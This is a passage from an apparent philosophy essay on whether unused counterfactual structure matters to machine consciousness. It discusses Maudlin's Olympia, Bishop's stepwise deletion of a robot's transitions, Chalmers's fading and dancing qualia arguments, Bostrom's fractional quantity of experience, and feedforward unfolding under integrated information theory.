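Mallah's defence helps least with Olympia. With the metal blocks in place, only the armature can work, and its motion doesn't depend on what the troughs contain. The armature resembles his film replay, so by his standard it implements no interesting computation. But he accepts that experience can depend on complicated inactive parts, which suggests that the complete Olympia could have a toothache. The metal blocks would then end the toothache, as Maudlin said.

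Mallah tries to make this less strange by pointing out that inactive parts still obey the laws of motion when the forces on them cancel, so they have "if-then" properties even at rest. This is a fair reply to the claim that idle gears do nothing. But the gears obey the same laws when a piece of metal hangs between them, so the reply doesn't explain why the metal should affect the experience.

Mallah's rule about what a physical state may reveal suggests a better answer. Klara could reach the same internal state by many routes, and its gears needn't show which one it took. But in a working Olympia, the armature reaches a given place in the row only if every earlier trough held what τ prescribes. Its position therefore reveals earlier values that the program's state alone might not, as the pointer of the scale does. If that breaks the rule, even the complete Olympia never ran π, so there was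 no toothache for the blocks to end. Mallah doesn't draw this conclusion, and he says the rule is stricter than it has to be, so this argument doesn't settle the matter.

The armature may also have more structure of its own than Maudlin allows. Jesse Mazer, quoted in a mailing-list reply by Bruno Marchal (Bruno, 2009), suggests listing facts about what actually happened in a system and asking which follow from which, given the laws. Two systems would have the same causal structure if their facts followed from one another in the same pattern, regardless of what would have happened in other circumstances. In Olympia, when the armature fills or empties a trough, it also changes any trough joined to it by a pipe, perhaps one it hasn't reached yet. Mazer thinks this might be enough to give different programs markedly different causal structures.

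Marchal answers that causal structure has no physical role in Maudlin's argument, so anyone who ties consciousness to that structure must give up the supervenience thesis. This seems too quick, since water does move through the pipes, but the pipes contribute very little. Maloney works through a small Olympia with five troughs, in which pipes join the first, fourth and fifth, and another joins the second and third. The armature empties the third trough and later fills the fifth, so the pipes only change troughs it has already passed. In Maudlin's design, a pipe can change a trough before the armature arrives, but the armature still does what it would have done there anyway. The machine that adds 1 to 3 has no pipes, because its run never returns to a trough.

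Adding a check at every step wouldn't be enough either. Suppose the builder of the adding machine removes the copies of Klara and connects each float to a brake, so that the armature stops as soon as a trough holds the wrong amount of water. If the tape holds 3, the armature leaves 4, but if it holds any other number from 0 to 7, the armature stops before it finishes. This machine checks for derailment at each trough and halts on the wrong input, like the computer with the fuse. But it does so by comparing the troughs with a stored list, as a combination lock does.

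Klara is different because it uses the same two responses at every trough, and a run that starts from 3 uses both. If someone stripped out every response that this run didn't use, Klara could still add 1 to any number from 0 to 6. That is a reason to count the stripped Klara as closely related to the original and to exclude the armature with brakes. But this reason concerns how a machine's responses are organised, which neither a check at every step nor a count of matching rows captures.

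## Bishop's robot: deleting unused transitions one at a time

Klara could lose every response its run didn't use and still carry out the run exactly as before. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop deletes a robot's unused transitions one at a time and asks when its experience would begin to change. He adapts the method from Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), which uses a series of small changes to a brain to argue that experience depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Bishop thinks small changes can also show that unused organisation makes no difference to experience.

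### Replacing a brain with chips

Chalmers defends the principle of *organisational invariance*, which holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has experiences of exactly the same kind. A functional organisation, like Chalmers's combinatorial-state automaton, consists of a system's parts, their possible states and the rules by which they respond to inputs and to one another. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, because otherwise the principle would imply that a sleeping twin has the same experiences as a twin who is awake.

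Two machines that differ only in the bell instruction have different organisations. The principle doesn't imply that a different organisation brings a different experience, so it doesn't settle whether the two machines have the same toothache.

The *fading qualia* argument for the principle starts by supposing that the principle is false. In the imagined case, a silicon robot has the same organisation as a man watching a basketball game but feels nothing, because silicon can't support experience. Surgeons turn the man into a copy of the robot by replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. He experiences bright red and yellow uniforms at the start and nothing at the end, so his experience must disappear somewhere along the way.

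If the experience disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron would wipe out a whole field of experience, and swapping the neuron and the chip back and forth would make it disappear and return. Chalmers finds this bizarre, since no known fundamental law has such abrupt jumps. If the experience faded, someone in the middle of the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see tepid pink where the man saw bright red and feel a twinge where the man had a throbbing headache. But Joe's organisation hasn't changed, so he would still exclaim about the bright uniforms, and if judging depends on how the brain functions, he would also judge that they look bright. He would be a rational person who was mistaken about nearly everything he felt. Chalmers thinks it is much more likely that the experience never faded.

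John Searle had described the middle of the series differently. His patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient could account for this new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing what they did when he was enjoying the game, and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did.

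If the argument works, the robot feels something, but it might still see blue where the man sees red. Chalmers uses the *dancing qualia* argument against this possibility. Suppose the surgeons replace the brain in ten equal stages. At least one stage must change the man's experience of colour by a noticeable amount, because ten changes too small to notice wouldn't add up to the difference between red and blue. The surgeons could install the chips for that stage as a backup beside the neurons they copy, with a switch between the two. Each flip would change the colour the man sees when he looks at an apple, but he wouldn't notice, however closely he was attending.

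Chalmers assumes that the backup makes no difference until someone flips the switch, and remarks that he might as well have eaten it. He can treat this case differently from Maudlin's metal block that touches nothing, though his assumption sounds like Maudlin's view of the block. The block changes what Olympia would do with another tape, whereas the backup would do just what the neurons do, so installing it doesn't change the rules for how the man's parts respond.

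*Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) claims that Chalmers' argument has a gap that nobody can close. Chalmers takes the objection to be that the neural and silicon versions are two separate systems, so the colour doesn't change for any single observer. He replies that someone who has a small circuit replaced is still the same person.

### Thirty-four deletions

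Bishop's robot, R1, runs a program that gives it experiences if Chalmers is right. A red square stays in front of its camera, and the robot keeps reporting the colour. Because the input is constant, most of the program can't run. Bishop illustrates this with a machine described by Turing, a wheel that turns through three positions, lights a lamp at one of them and stops while a brake is on. Its transition table has six entries, one for each combination of position and brake setting. The machine cycles through three of them if the brake stays off and uses only one if it stays on.

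Suppose R1 has 10 states and can receive 4 different inputs. Its table then has 40 transitions. A run of 6 steps uses at most 6 of them, so an engineer could delete at least 34 without altering the run. Thirty of these are for the three inputs that never arrive. The rest are for the red square, but start from states that the robot takes no step from during the run.

Bishop deletes the unused transitions one by one until the robot can only go through a fixed sequence of states, which he argues is like the one Putnam found in a rock. If R1 sees bright red and the final robot doesn't, the experience must begin to change at some deletion. But the robots before and after that deletion go through the same states and differ only in a transition that neither makes, so a computationalist would have to say that the unused transition affects what the robot experiences. If no deletion changes the experience,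 the final robot sees red too, and Bishop concludes that any open physical system would have the same experience.

*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), a conference talk on Bishop's paper, describes a dilemma for computationalists much like Bartlett's. In this version, they must choose between a weakly causal notion of computation and the strongly causal one that Chalmers defends.

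### What a deletion removes

How much the clockwork robot resembles a rock depends on how the engineer deletes the transitions. The engineer can leave a gap in the table, so that the robot stops if it ever needs the missing entry. Or the engineer can make the robot go to the same next state whatever the input, which is closer to what Bishop describes, since he replaces each branching transition with one that doesn't branch.

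The difference matters because a branch in a program normally involves a test. During the run, R1 checks whether the square is red before it goes on. Deleting only what R1 would have done on finding a blue square leaves that check in place. But if the robot no longer checks, the engineer has removed something that did happen, and Bishop can no longer say that the two robots differ only in what they never do.

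The three-gate circuit has a similar problem. On the run with a = 1 and b = 0, we can turn it into the frozen circuit by changing five rows, none of which the run uses:

| Gate | Row changed | Gate's value in that row | Single change that used to affect this gate and no longer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| g2 | a = 0, b = 0 | 0 becomes 1 | turning a off |
| output | g1 = 0, g2 = 0 | 0 becomes 1 | turning g2 off |
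| g1 | a = 1, b = 1 | 1 becomes 0 | turning b on |
| output | g1 = 1, g2 = 1 | 0 becomes 1 | turning g1 on |
| output | g1 = 1, g2 = 0 | 0 becomes 1 | none, since reaching this row takes two changes |

The trace stays the same throughout, as in Bishop's series. But once we change the row for a = 0 and b = 0, g2 would be on whatever the value of a, so by the one-flip test a no longer causes g2 to be on. Whether a caused g2 to be on therefore depended partly on a row that the run never uses. So someone who accepts the link thesis and tests for links by flipping values can't let Bishop delete every unused row.

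A link can also be understood as something that actually passes between parts. On this view, an engineer can make the same change to the state-transition table with or without breaking the link. Disconnecting g2 from its inputs and holding it at 1 breaks the link, because the signal from a no longer does anything. The engineer could instead leave the gate as it is and add a detector that would turn g2 on if a and b were both 0. The link then survives, because the signal from a still turns g2 on while the detector does nothing, like the idle voltage clamp. So the robot's experience is at risk only when the engineer cuts a connection that was carrying a signal, and the table doesn't show when that happens.

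A table of ten overall states also shows no parts for signals to pass between. Once the engineer has removed the unused transitions, such a description doesn't distinguish the clockwork robot from a clock. This helps Bishop extend his argument from the robot to the rock, but Chalmers had already rejected that kind of description as a model of a mind.

### The stuck camera

Chalmers replies that Bishop's series differs from his own because each deletion changes the robot's functional organisation, whereas replacing neurons with chips preserves the brain's. Organisational invariance therefore doesn't apply to the robot. He grants that something like Bishop's series may be possible, but says that it turns the robot into a "wind-up" system that can carry out only one run. This would plausibly destroy the robot's beliefs and other cognitive states gradually. Its experience could then fade without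 leaving a rational subject who was wrong about it, because the robot would be losing its rationality too.

Bishop's paper already answers an earlier version of this reply, that the stripped robot merely acts like a clockwork toy. He imagines that a damaged connection affects R1's frame store, the memory that holds the picture from its camera. The store now permanently holds a red square, so R1 reports red whatever is in front of it. But its program hasn't changed, and it reads the same numbers from the store as it did when it was looking at a real red square. Bishop infers that its experience hasn't changed either, and compares it to a person hallucinating red. He argues that if R1 can stop responding to what is in front of it and still see red, insensitivity to input can't be what deprives the clockwork robot of experience.

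Chalmers answers that a blind person has also lost sensitivity to a kind of input, but still has cognitive processes that would respond to different signals. He finds it most plausible that an ordinary person and a blind person are both conscious, and that a humanoid preprogrammed to go through a single series of brain states isn't. R1 with a faulty frame store is like the blind person, since it still has all 40 transitions and would use different ones if the contents of the store changed. The example shows that experience doesn't require sensitivity to the outside world, as dreams already suggest, but leaves open whether it requires a system's parts to be sensitive to one another.

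But we can take the example further than Bishop does. Suppose nobody can repair the frame store, and an engineer deletes the 30 transitions for other inputs to save memory. If Chalmers agrees that the robot still sees red, he has accepted most of the 34 deletions. He could disagree, arguing that the robot believes the square is red partly because it would have believed something else if the store had held a different picture. On that view, the robot's experience would depend on transitions that it couldn't have used while the fault lasted.

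Chalmers admits that it may be hard to see how sensitivity to alternatives could affect experience, but adds that it is hard to see how any physical property could. He thinks that contingent laws connect the physical world with experience, and that these laws could plausibly involve dispositions as well as events. This position is consistent, and it considerably weakens Bishop's complaint. It is less useful to a computationalist who hoped that the computation itself would explain the experience, because it treats the connection as a basic law.

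### Whether the subject could notice

The subjects in both series keep giving the same reports. Joe keeps praising the uniforms as chips replace his neurons, and Bishop's robot keeps saying "red" through all 34 deletions. But Joe could still answer any question the man could have answered, whereas the half-stripped robot might get stuck or still say "red" if we asked it an unexpected question or showed it a blue square.

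This matters because Chalmers's premise covers only rational subjects whose minds are working properly. He allows that other people can be badly wrong about their experience. Some blind people, for example, insist that they can see, and he sets these cases aside because something has impaired the patients' ability to form beliefs. By the end of Bishop's series, the robot is far more impaired than those patients, so its steady reports of red are little reason to think that it sees red.

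Early in the series, the premise supports Bishop almost as well as it supports Chalmers. A robot that has lost one of its 40 transitions is hardly irrational, yet if the red turned pink at the first deletion, the robot would be wrong about a colour it was attending to. The premise therefore gives some reason to think that experience survives a few deletions, which is all the insensitivity claim needs, but much less reason to think that it survives all of them.

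Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, argues that the premise doesn't even support Chalmers. A simulated furnace can't heat a real house, however closely it mirrors the causal structure of a real furnace, and Harnad thinks feeling may be like heat in this respect. If so, flipping the switch in the dancing qualia argument could take someone from feeling to not feeling. Chalmers stipulates that the switch doesn't change behaviour, so the person would still say "I am feeling" after they had stopped feeling, and it would be false.

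Chalmers has answered that his argument concerns what the subject could observe, not what onlookers could. Harnad anticipates this answer by pointing out that noticing also feels like something, so we can't assume that a system notices anything just because it functions as if it did. Harnad's objection damages Bishop's use of the robot's reports at least as much, because Bishop fixes every word the robot will say before he asks whether its experience has changed.

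Bartlett's version of the deletion argument doesn't rely on the reports. He allows that sensitivity to other inputs is a plausible requirement for cognition, since we wouldn't say that a robot recognises a square as red if it would have called any square red. But he thinks the requirement is much less plausible for experience. On this version, Chalmers may be right that the deletions destroy the robot's beliefs, but the robot can still see red without those beliefs.

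This answers Chalmers's reply, but it also gives up the premise that made the gradual series persuasive. The fading qualia argument depends on a system's judgements matching its experience, and Bartlett's clockwork robot sees vivid red but can't judge that it does. Anyone who accepts this can't also argue that the experience must have survived because the robot would have noticed losing it. They have to rely directly on the idea behind Maudlin's supervenience thesis, that what a system feels depends on what happens in it.

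### Experience that shrinks or becomes indeterminate

Mallah offers his partial-brain thought experiment as an answer to Bishop. Joe has a faint experience and takes it for a vivid one, and Searle's patient knows that he is going blind. In the partial brain, by contrast, the remaining experience needn't be any dimmer, and the remaining parts are not mistaken about it.

As parts of Bishop's robot become replays, they would stop contributing to its experience, and only the parts that still respond to their inputs would contribute. The robot would still say "red", because the replaying parts send the right signals to the others. Mallah recognises that opponents of Chalmers can use the same idea. If silicon can't support experience, replacing neurons with chips could shrink the man's experience without him ever being wrong about the experience he still had.

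This reply works only if the robot has separate parts, because a robot described only by its overall state has no parts to lose. It also covers only deletions that turn a part into a replay, not the loss of something like the bell instruction. And someone who holds the trace thesis would deny that a replaying part contributes nothing.

Mogensen (2024) gives another account of the middle of the series in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. He says Chalmers now considers the fading qualia argument stronger than the dancing qualia argument. Suppose experience is a kind of activity in brain tissue. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less clear whether the thing in Joe's head counts as a brain. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the man's vivid experience, although he definitely doesn't have a fainter one. No single replacement ends the experience, just as removing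 a single grain never stops a pile of sand from being a heap.

Chalmers denies that his argument is like the puzzle about the heap. He accepts that there may be a continuum between experience and no experience. His only objection is that Joe, in the middle of it, would have to be conscious but wrong about what he feels. Mogensen's Joe avoids this objection because he is never definitely in that state.

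Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries, which we can't discover. On their view, one replacement would have to end the experience. Mogensen uses an analogy to make this seem less strange. If someone keeps writing that Kim is wearing bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly each time, the writing fades until there is no sentence left, but the socks it describes don't become paler along the way. The brain activity that carries an experience might likewise degrade while the uniforms look as bright as ever, until it can no longer carry the experience. Mogensen distinguishes the idea that experience becomes indeterminate from Nick Bostrom's proposal that its quantity falls while its quality stays the same.

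The account has a problem if the surgeons replace all the neurons for vision first. If the rest of the brain could still support hearing and touch, Joe would be blind and unaware of it, the sort of mistake Chalmers finds incredible. To avoid this, Mogensen needs a form of *holism*, on which activity in one part of the brain is conscious only because it belongs to a larger conscious whole. Joe's hearing would then be as indeterminate as his sight. Mogensen is confident that consciousness has vague boundaries, but he wavers on holism. Holism is also hard to reconcile with Mallah's reply, on which the remaining parts of a brain keep their share of the experience.

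A computationalist could treat Bishop's deletions in the same way. The number of alternatives a robot needs to run the right program may be vague, just as the amount of tissue needed to make a brain is vague. On this view, the robot runs the program with 40 transitions and doesn't with 6, but no single deletion stops it from running the program.

This addresses when the red would disappear, but not Bishop's main complaint. Surgeons who replace a firing neuron change what is going on in the brain, but Bishop can delete an unused transition without changing anything the robot does. Even if it only gradually becomes less clear that the robot sees red, its experience still depends on transitions that it never makes. Bishop could make the same complaint by deleting all 34 at once.

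## The machine that gets it right by luck: reliability and quantity of experience

Bishop's robot is certain to complete its run, however many unused transitions an engineer deletes. A computer with unreliable parts might complete the same run only by luck. Most attempts would go wrong, but very rarely one would match a reliable computer's run step for step. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, concludes that in such a run the unreliable computer could have exactly the same experience as the reliable one, but less of it.

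### A sheet of insulation

Bostrom comes to this question through a puzzle about counting. He assumes that a computer running the right program has experiences, and imagines one made of copper wires. An imaginary plane runs along each wire and divides it into an upper and a lower half. Current flows along both halves, but none crosses the plane. Someone then slides a thin sheet of insulation into each wire along this plane, and splits the memory registers and logic gates in the same way. They then pull the halves apart, which leaves two computers running the same program in step.

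If two computers in the same state have two experiences, there was one stream of experience at the start and there are two at the end. Drawing an imaginary plane can't have added the second, and the last step only moves apart computers that already worked separately. Bostrom infers that the second stream began when the insulation went in. But the insulation left every current the same and removed only a counterfactual dependence. Before the insulation went in, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed through the lower half instead.

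This change would leave the run the same yet add an experience, which conflicts with Maudlin's supervenience thesis. A defender of the thesis could reply that electrons in real copper wander across the plane even when there is no overall current, so the sheet does stop some activity. But it is hard to believe that this random movement kept the number of experiences down to one.

The premise about two computers is easier to question. Zuboff, who wrote the scattered-brain story, has argued that identical brains share a single experience. Bostrom replies that copying a brain in agony would then add no pain. In an infinite universe, where chance produces every possible brain state somewhere, nobody could cause any pain, because the same experience would exist anyway. Zuboff's view would also weaken scientific evidence. Some observers in such a universe measure the cosmic background radiation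 at 3.1 K when it is really 2.7 K. A reading of 2.7 K is good evidence because far more observers get it, but if identical experiences counted only once, the wrong reading would be as common as the right one. Bostrom thinks ethics can bear on how many experiences there are because these consequences are part of what gives the question its content.

Someone who accepts the premise but thinks idle connections never matter could say that there were already two streams before the insulation went in. But we can divide a wire along any number of imaginary planes, so by that reasoning the original computer would have had any number of streams. In *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, Mallah measures the amount of an experience by the number of independent implementations of its computation, which also requires a rule for what makes implementations independent.

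A better reply is to limit the insensitivity claim to what an experience is like. The sheet doesn't turn a toothache into an itch or make it milder, since both streams contain the toothache that the single stream had. And how many things there are often depends on connections that are doing nothing. If we cut a piece of paper in two, there are two pieces, even if nobody was pulling on either half.

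### Insulation that leaks

Bostrom next asks what happens when the separation is incomplete, for example if an engineer insulates the computer a few parts at a time. Doubling single gates adds no experience, because their outputs merge again at once and a single gate is too simple to support an experience. But once a large enough stretch of circuit runs separately for long enough, the part of the experience that depends on it occurs twice in full. There might be two toothaches, for example, but only one experience of the room.

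The engineer could instead put a leaky insulator through the whole machine at once. At each moment, it lets a signal cross with probability P. There is one computer if P is 1 and two if P is 0. If P is high, signals normally cross so often that the halves can't work separately. On an extremely rare run, though, no signal crosses, and the halves behave just as they would with perfect insulation.

One could say this run contains two streams of experience, because the halves were separate. Or one could say that a system must be somewhat reliable before it implements a computation, and that these halves only mimicked two computers. But reliability comes in degrees, so on the second view the number of experiences might be a matter of degree too. Bostrom asks whether there could be 1.78 experiences. He points out that the same problem arises for a single computer with unreliable parts, so denying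 that identical computers have separate experiences doesn't avoid it.

### Three lucky computers

An AND gate should output 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom describes one that follows this rule 95% of the time and otherwise may pick its output at random. He models it as a reliable core with a chance device that sometimes disables it. He also describes a gate with no reliable core, which simply has a certain probability of giving each output. If the first gate guesses 0 and 1 equally often when it fails, the chances of getting a 1 are as follows:

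| Inputs | Reliable gate | Gate that fails 5% of the time and then guesses | Gate that is probabilistic by nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.99 |

Bostrom uses these gates to distinguish three ways in which a computer could complete a run by luck. Suppose the run takes 1,000 gate operations, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others:

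| What happens on the run | Calculation | Chance | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate malfunctions | 0.95^1000 | about 5 in 10^23 | the computer implements the program |
| All outputs are right, though some gates may malfunction and guess correctly | 0.975^1000 | about 1 in 10^11 | if any gate malfunctions, the computer only mimics the program |
| Every gate is probabilistic by nature, and all outputs are right | 0.99^1000 | about 4 in 10^5 | the experience occurs in a fractional quantity |

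In the first case, Bostrom uses Klein's account of dispositions. Every gate had the disposition that the program requires and exercised it. The chance devices could have disabled the gates but never did, so they made no difference. This supports the insensitivity claim, because the lucky computer differs from a reliable one only in that its gates were at risk of being disabled.

In the second case, the chance devices disabled some of the dispositions, so Bostrom says a chance process mimicked the program. If every gate failed but produced the correct output by chance, the computer would be like Mallah's heap of randomly flipping switches. Anyone who holds the link thesis can accept both verdicts, because inputs cause outputs throughout the first run but not at the failed gates in the second.

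The verdict on the second case is harsher than it looks, however, because a correct run of 1,000 operations would typically include about 26 lucky guesses and 974 gates that worked. Only about 5 in 10^12 of the correct runs would include no guesses. It may be right that the computer doesn't implement the whole program if even one gate guesses, but it would be strange if one correct guess eliminated the experience of a toothache. When only part of a computer is insulated, Bostrom counts whatever experience that part could support by itself. By the same standard, the parts of the circuit that worked should still support much of the experience. He doesn't discuss this possibility.

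### 0.85 of a mind

For the third case, Bostrom imagines a series of computers that all happen to complete the same run. The first computer's gates are perfectly reliable, the next computer's are very slightly random, and so on, until the last computer's gates ignore their inputs. The first computer implements the program and the last doesn't. Bostrom says computers near the start also implement it, given what we know about the parts of real computers.

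A computer in the middle of the series can't have just a fragment of the experience, because every gate is equally unreliable and there is no reason for one fragment to survive rather than another. Bostrom also doesn't find it plausible that a very slight increase in the gates' randomness, at some exact point, would wipe out the whole experience. He concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly along the series while its quality stays the same, so a computer in the middle might have, for instance, 0.85 of a mind.

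Bostrom explains this quantity by comparing one person in pain with two. If two people have the same toothache, there is more pain than if only one does, although neither hurts more. When the quantity of a pain drops from 1 to 0.3, there is less pain in that same sense. So a toothache with a quantity of 0.85 doesn't feel 85% as bad or last 85% as long, but a hundred computers with 0.85 of a toothache each would contain as much pain as 85 reliable ones. Bostrom considers calling the quantity "intensity" but thinks the word misleading, since a less intense pain feels different.

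There is no clear example of this in ordinary life. When someone drifts off to sleep, their experience becomes more fragmented and diffuse, so its quality changes. Bostrom allows that its quantity may change too, but says this isn't obvious.

He also gives no formula for the fraction. If we used the chance that a gate is right, which is 0.99 for the gates in his table, the last computer would have half an experience instead of none, because a gate that ignores its inputs and tosses a fair coin is right half the time. If we used the chance that the whole run comes out right, which is about 0.00004 for 1,000 operations, an experience would shrink drastically just by lasting twice as long, since the quantity for 2,000 operations would be about 2 in 10^9. A third measure is how much the inputs change the chance of getting a 1, which is 0.99 minus 0.01, or 0.98. This falls to zero for a coin toss,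 but so does its square, and Bostrom's argument gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*, raise the general problem of what could make a system amount to 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. They say the answer isn't obvious, but they don't think this rules out fractional subjects. They have never seen a well-developed argument against them from anyone who takes consciousness to depend on the workings of bodies and brains.

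The fraction also depends on where the randomness comes from. Suppose a gate has a reliable core that works 98% of the time, and otherwise guesses 0 or 1 with equal chance. It gives the right output 99% of the time, like the gate in Bostrom's table, so we couldn't distinguish the two by testing their inputs and outputs. Yet a successful run of 1,000 operations with guessing gates would almost always include some lucky guesses, about ten on average, so by Bostrom's second verdict the computer would only have mimicked the program. With the gates in his table, it would have a fraction of the experience. Bostrom can defend the difference by saying that what goes on inside a gate matters, and he doesn't claim that every kind of unreliability involves a core and a chance device. But whether a computer has any toothache would then depend on how each gate produces its errors, even in a run where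 every output is correct.

Someone who holds the link thesis could reject the idea of fractional experience. When a probabilistic gate receives two 1s and outputs 1, they could say that its inputs caused the output, even though they might have failed to. If a drug cures 99% of patients and someone takes it and recovers, we don't say that it cured 99% of that person. A lucky run would then have the whole experience, and the gates' unreliability would only be a fact about what could have happened but didn't. This fits the idea that experience depends on what a system actually does. However, the whole experience would have to vanish at the point where the gates become fair coins. That point isn't arbitrary, because the inputs stop making any difference there. But a gate that is right 50.01% of the time hardly differs from a coin, and it is doubtful that its inputs cause its output on any given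 occasion.

### What fractions do to fading qualia

In Chalmers's fading qualia argument, Joe's experience would have to vanish all at once or grow dimmer without his noticing. Bostrom adds a third possibility, that the quantity of Joe's experience falls while the basketball uniforms look just as bright to him throughout. In the middle of the series, Joe would still be right about how they look. Bostrom says this undermines one argument for organisational invariance, but he allows that the principle may well be plausible on other grounds.

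Mogensen objects that a difference in quantity isn't enough to answer Chalmers. If the experience keeps its character however much its quantity falls, the silicon robot at the end is conscious, as Chalmers says. If it keeps its character until the last step and then disappears, the man loses a vivid experience all at once, and Bostrom doesn't object when Chalmers dismisses that possibility. Bostrom could reply that Chalmers dismisses it because it would require an abrupt jump in the laws of nature. He could add that there is no jump if the quantity falls smoothly to zero while the character stays the same, as paint poured from a tin stays just as red until none is left.

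It is harder to see why chips would reduce the quantity of experience. Each chip does its neuron's job as reliably as the neuron did, so unreliability can't explain a loss. Bostrom also assumes computationalism when he argues for fractional quantities, and a computationalist would expect the silicon brain to have the man's experience in full. Someone who thinks silicon can't support experience can use the idea of fractional quantities, but needs a separate reason to think that each chip reduces the quantity.

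The idea could also apply to Bishop's robot. Each deletion would then reduce the quantity of the robot's experience of red without making the red less vivid. But this wouldn't answer Bishop's objection about unused transitions.

### A fraction, or no fact of the matter

Bostrom mentions the alternative that it is indeterminate whether computers in the middle of the series implement the program, and therefore whether they have the experience. He suggests that we could still use fractions to make our concept of a mind more precise, and that this might matter if someone builds such systems.

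The two views are easy to confuse. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that the number of subjects could be exactly 0.3589, which is fractional but determinate. It could also be indeterminate whether there is one subject or none, with no number in between being correct. In an earlier version of his paper, Mogensen similarly points out that "someone is in pain" is presumably no truer when two people are in pain than when one is, so less pain in Bostrom's sense isn't the same as it being less true that there is pain.

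They also differ on what a middle case would be like. In Bostrom's view, 0.85 of a toothache feels exactly like a toothache. If it is instead indeterminate whether a computer has an experience, there is no definite way its experience feels. Schwitzgebel's *Borderline consciousness* (2023) defends the possibility of such cases, arguing that the objection that they are inconceivable sets too demanding a standard. Schwitzgebel and Nelson explain that anyone who tries to imagine a borderline experience from the inside is looking for a definite feeling that a borderline case doesn't have.

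Bostrom's series gives us reason to doubt that there is a sharp boundary, but this supports either view. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue only that the number of subjects need not always be a determinate whole number. They note that even freezing water and a snapping beam pass through intermediate states when examined closely. Bostrom's argument for fractions also requires that experience can be added up and that there is a fact about how much each computer contributes. Without an account of what sets that amount, indeterminacy is the safer conclusion.

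The choice would affect what we ought to do. Suppose someone plans to run a thousand of these computers. On Bostrom's view, each would have half a toothache, so together they would contain as much pain as 500 ordinary toothaches, which is a definite reason not to run them. But if it is indeterminate whether each computer has a toothache, and they are all alike, running more of them would never make it definite that there is any pain.

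In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) still list "implementation robustness" among the ways the quantity of experience may vary, along with the number of copies, repetitions and duration, though they offer their propositions very tentatively. They say a more robust system might be a "more unambiguous instantiation of a particular computation". That description fits indeterminacy at least as well as it fits the 2006 argument, in which a gate that gives the right output 99% of the time is not ambiguous at all.

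## The unfolded network: same behaviour on every input, different causal structure

Olympia with its gears jammed, Bishop's stripped robot and Bostrom's lucky computers all complete their runs correctly, but would or might have gone wrong in other circumstances. An unfolded network, by contrast, gives the same outputs as the original network on every input, but different parts produce them, and those parts affect one another in a different pattern.

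Researchers usually start from a *recurrent* network, in which signals can loop back and affect a unit they have already passed through. Unfolding it produces a *feedforward* network, in which signals travel only from the inputs towards the outputs. This is awkward for theories on which consciousness requires loops, because if the two networks would behave identically in any experiment, it is hard to see what evidence could show that only the recurrent one is conscious.

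### A parity unit with and without its loop

A unit that stores a single bit is enough to show how unfolding works. The bit, s, starts at 0. At each step t the unit receives an input x(t), which is 0 or 1, and updates the bit by this rule:

s(t) = s(t − 1) XOR x(t)

The original three-gate circuit computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The unit outputs its new bit, so its output is 1 whenever it has received an odd number of 1s so far. The loop is the connection that carries the old bit back into the rule.

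We can remove the loop by writing out what the rule gives at each step. A circuit without a loop can then compute the first three outputs from the first three inputs:

- y1 = x1
- y2 = x1 XOR x2
- y3 = x1 XOR x2 XOR x3

If the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, both systems output 1, 1 and 0:

| Step | Input | Bit stored before the step | Output of the recurrent unit | Formula in the feedforward circuit | Its output |
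|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | x1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | x1 XOR x2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | x1 XOR x2 XOR x3 | 0 |

The feedforward circuit and the recurrent unit also agree on the other seven sequences of three inputs. The circuit has no components to process a fourth input, while the unit can go on indefinitely. But for any fixed number of steps, a long enough feedforward circuit will match the unit.

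There is more than one way to build the unfolded network. In a chain, one gate combines x1 with x2, and a second gate combines the result with x3. The chain goes through the same values as the recurrent unit, and each value still depends on the one before. Alternatively, the circuit could compute y3 directly from the three inputs, for instance by counting the 1s. If someone flips the first output from 1 to 0 before anything else uses it, both later outputs also flip in the recurrent unit and the chain, but not in the direct circuit. So unfolding always removes the loop, but it doesn't always stop each state from depending on the previous one.

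### Why a loop matters to integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory (IIT), whether a system has experiences can depend on whether it contains a loop. IIT starts from experience, as Albantakis (2025) explains in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, whereas most neuroscientific theories of consciousness start from observations of the brain. Its proponents look for properties that every experience has and turn each one into a requirement on the physical system that has the experience. For example, every experience is unified, so the system must be integrated, meaning that splitting it into parts would reduce its power to affect itself.

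The quantity Φ measures this integration. Roughly, we consider every way of dividing the system in two and blocking one part's influence on the other. For each division, we ask how much the block would change what the system's present state implies about its previous and next states. Φ depends on the division that makes the least difference. If one of the divisions makes no difference, Φ is 0.

A purely feedforward network can always be divided so that blocking all influence in one direction changes nothing, because its later layers send nothing back to its earlier ones. Its Φ is therefore 0, however large it is and however intelligently it behaves. The three-gate circuit had no loops either, so its Φ was 0 before anyone altered it.

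In the current version of IIT, set out in *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024), a set of units can be conscious only if its integrated information (Φ) is a maximum. Such a set is called a *complex*. What it experiences depends on its full cause-effect structure, which consists of the causes and effects that each group of units specifies in its current state, and how these overlap. So on IIT, two systems with the same outputs can differ in what they experience as well as in whether they experience anything.

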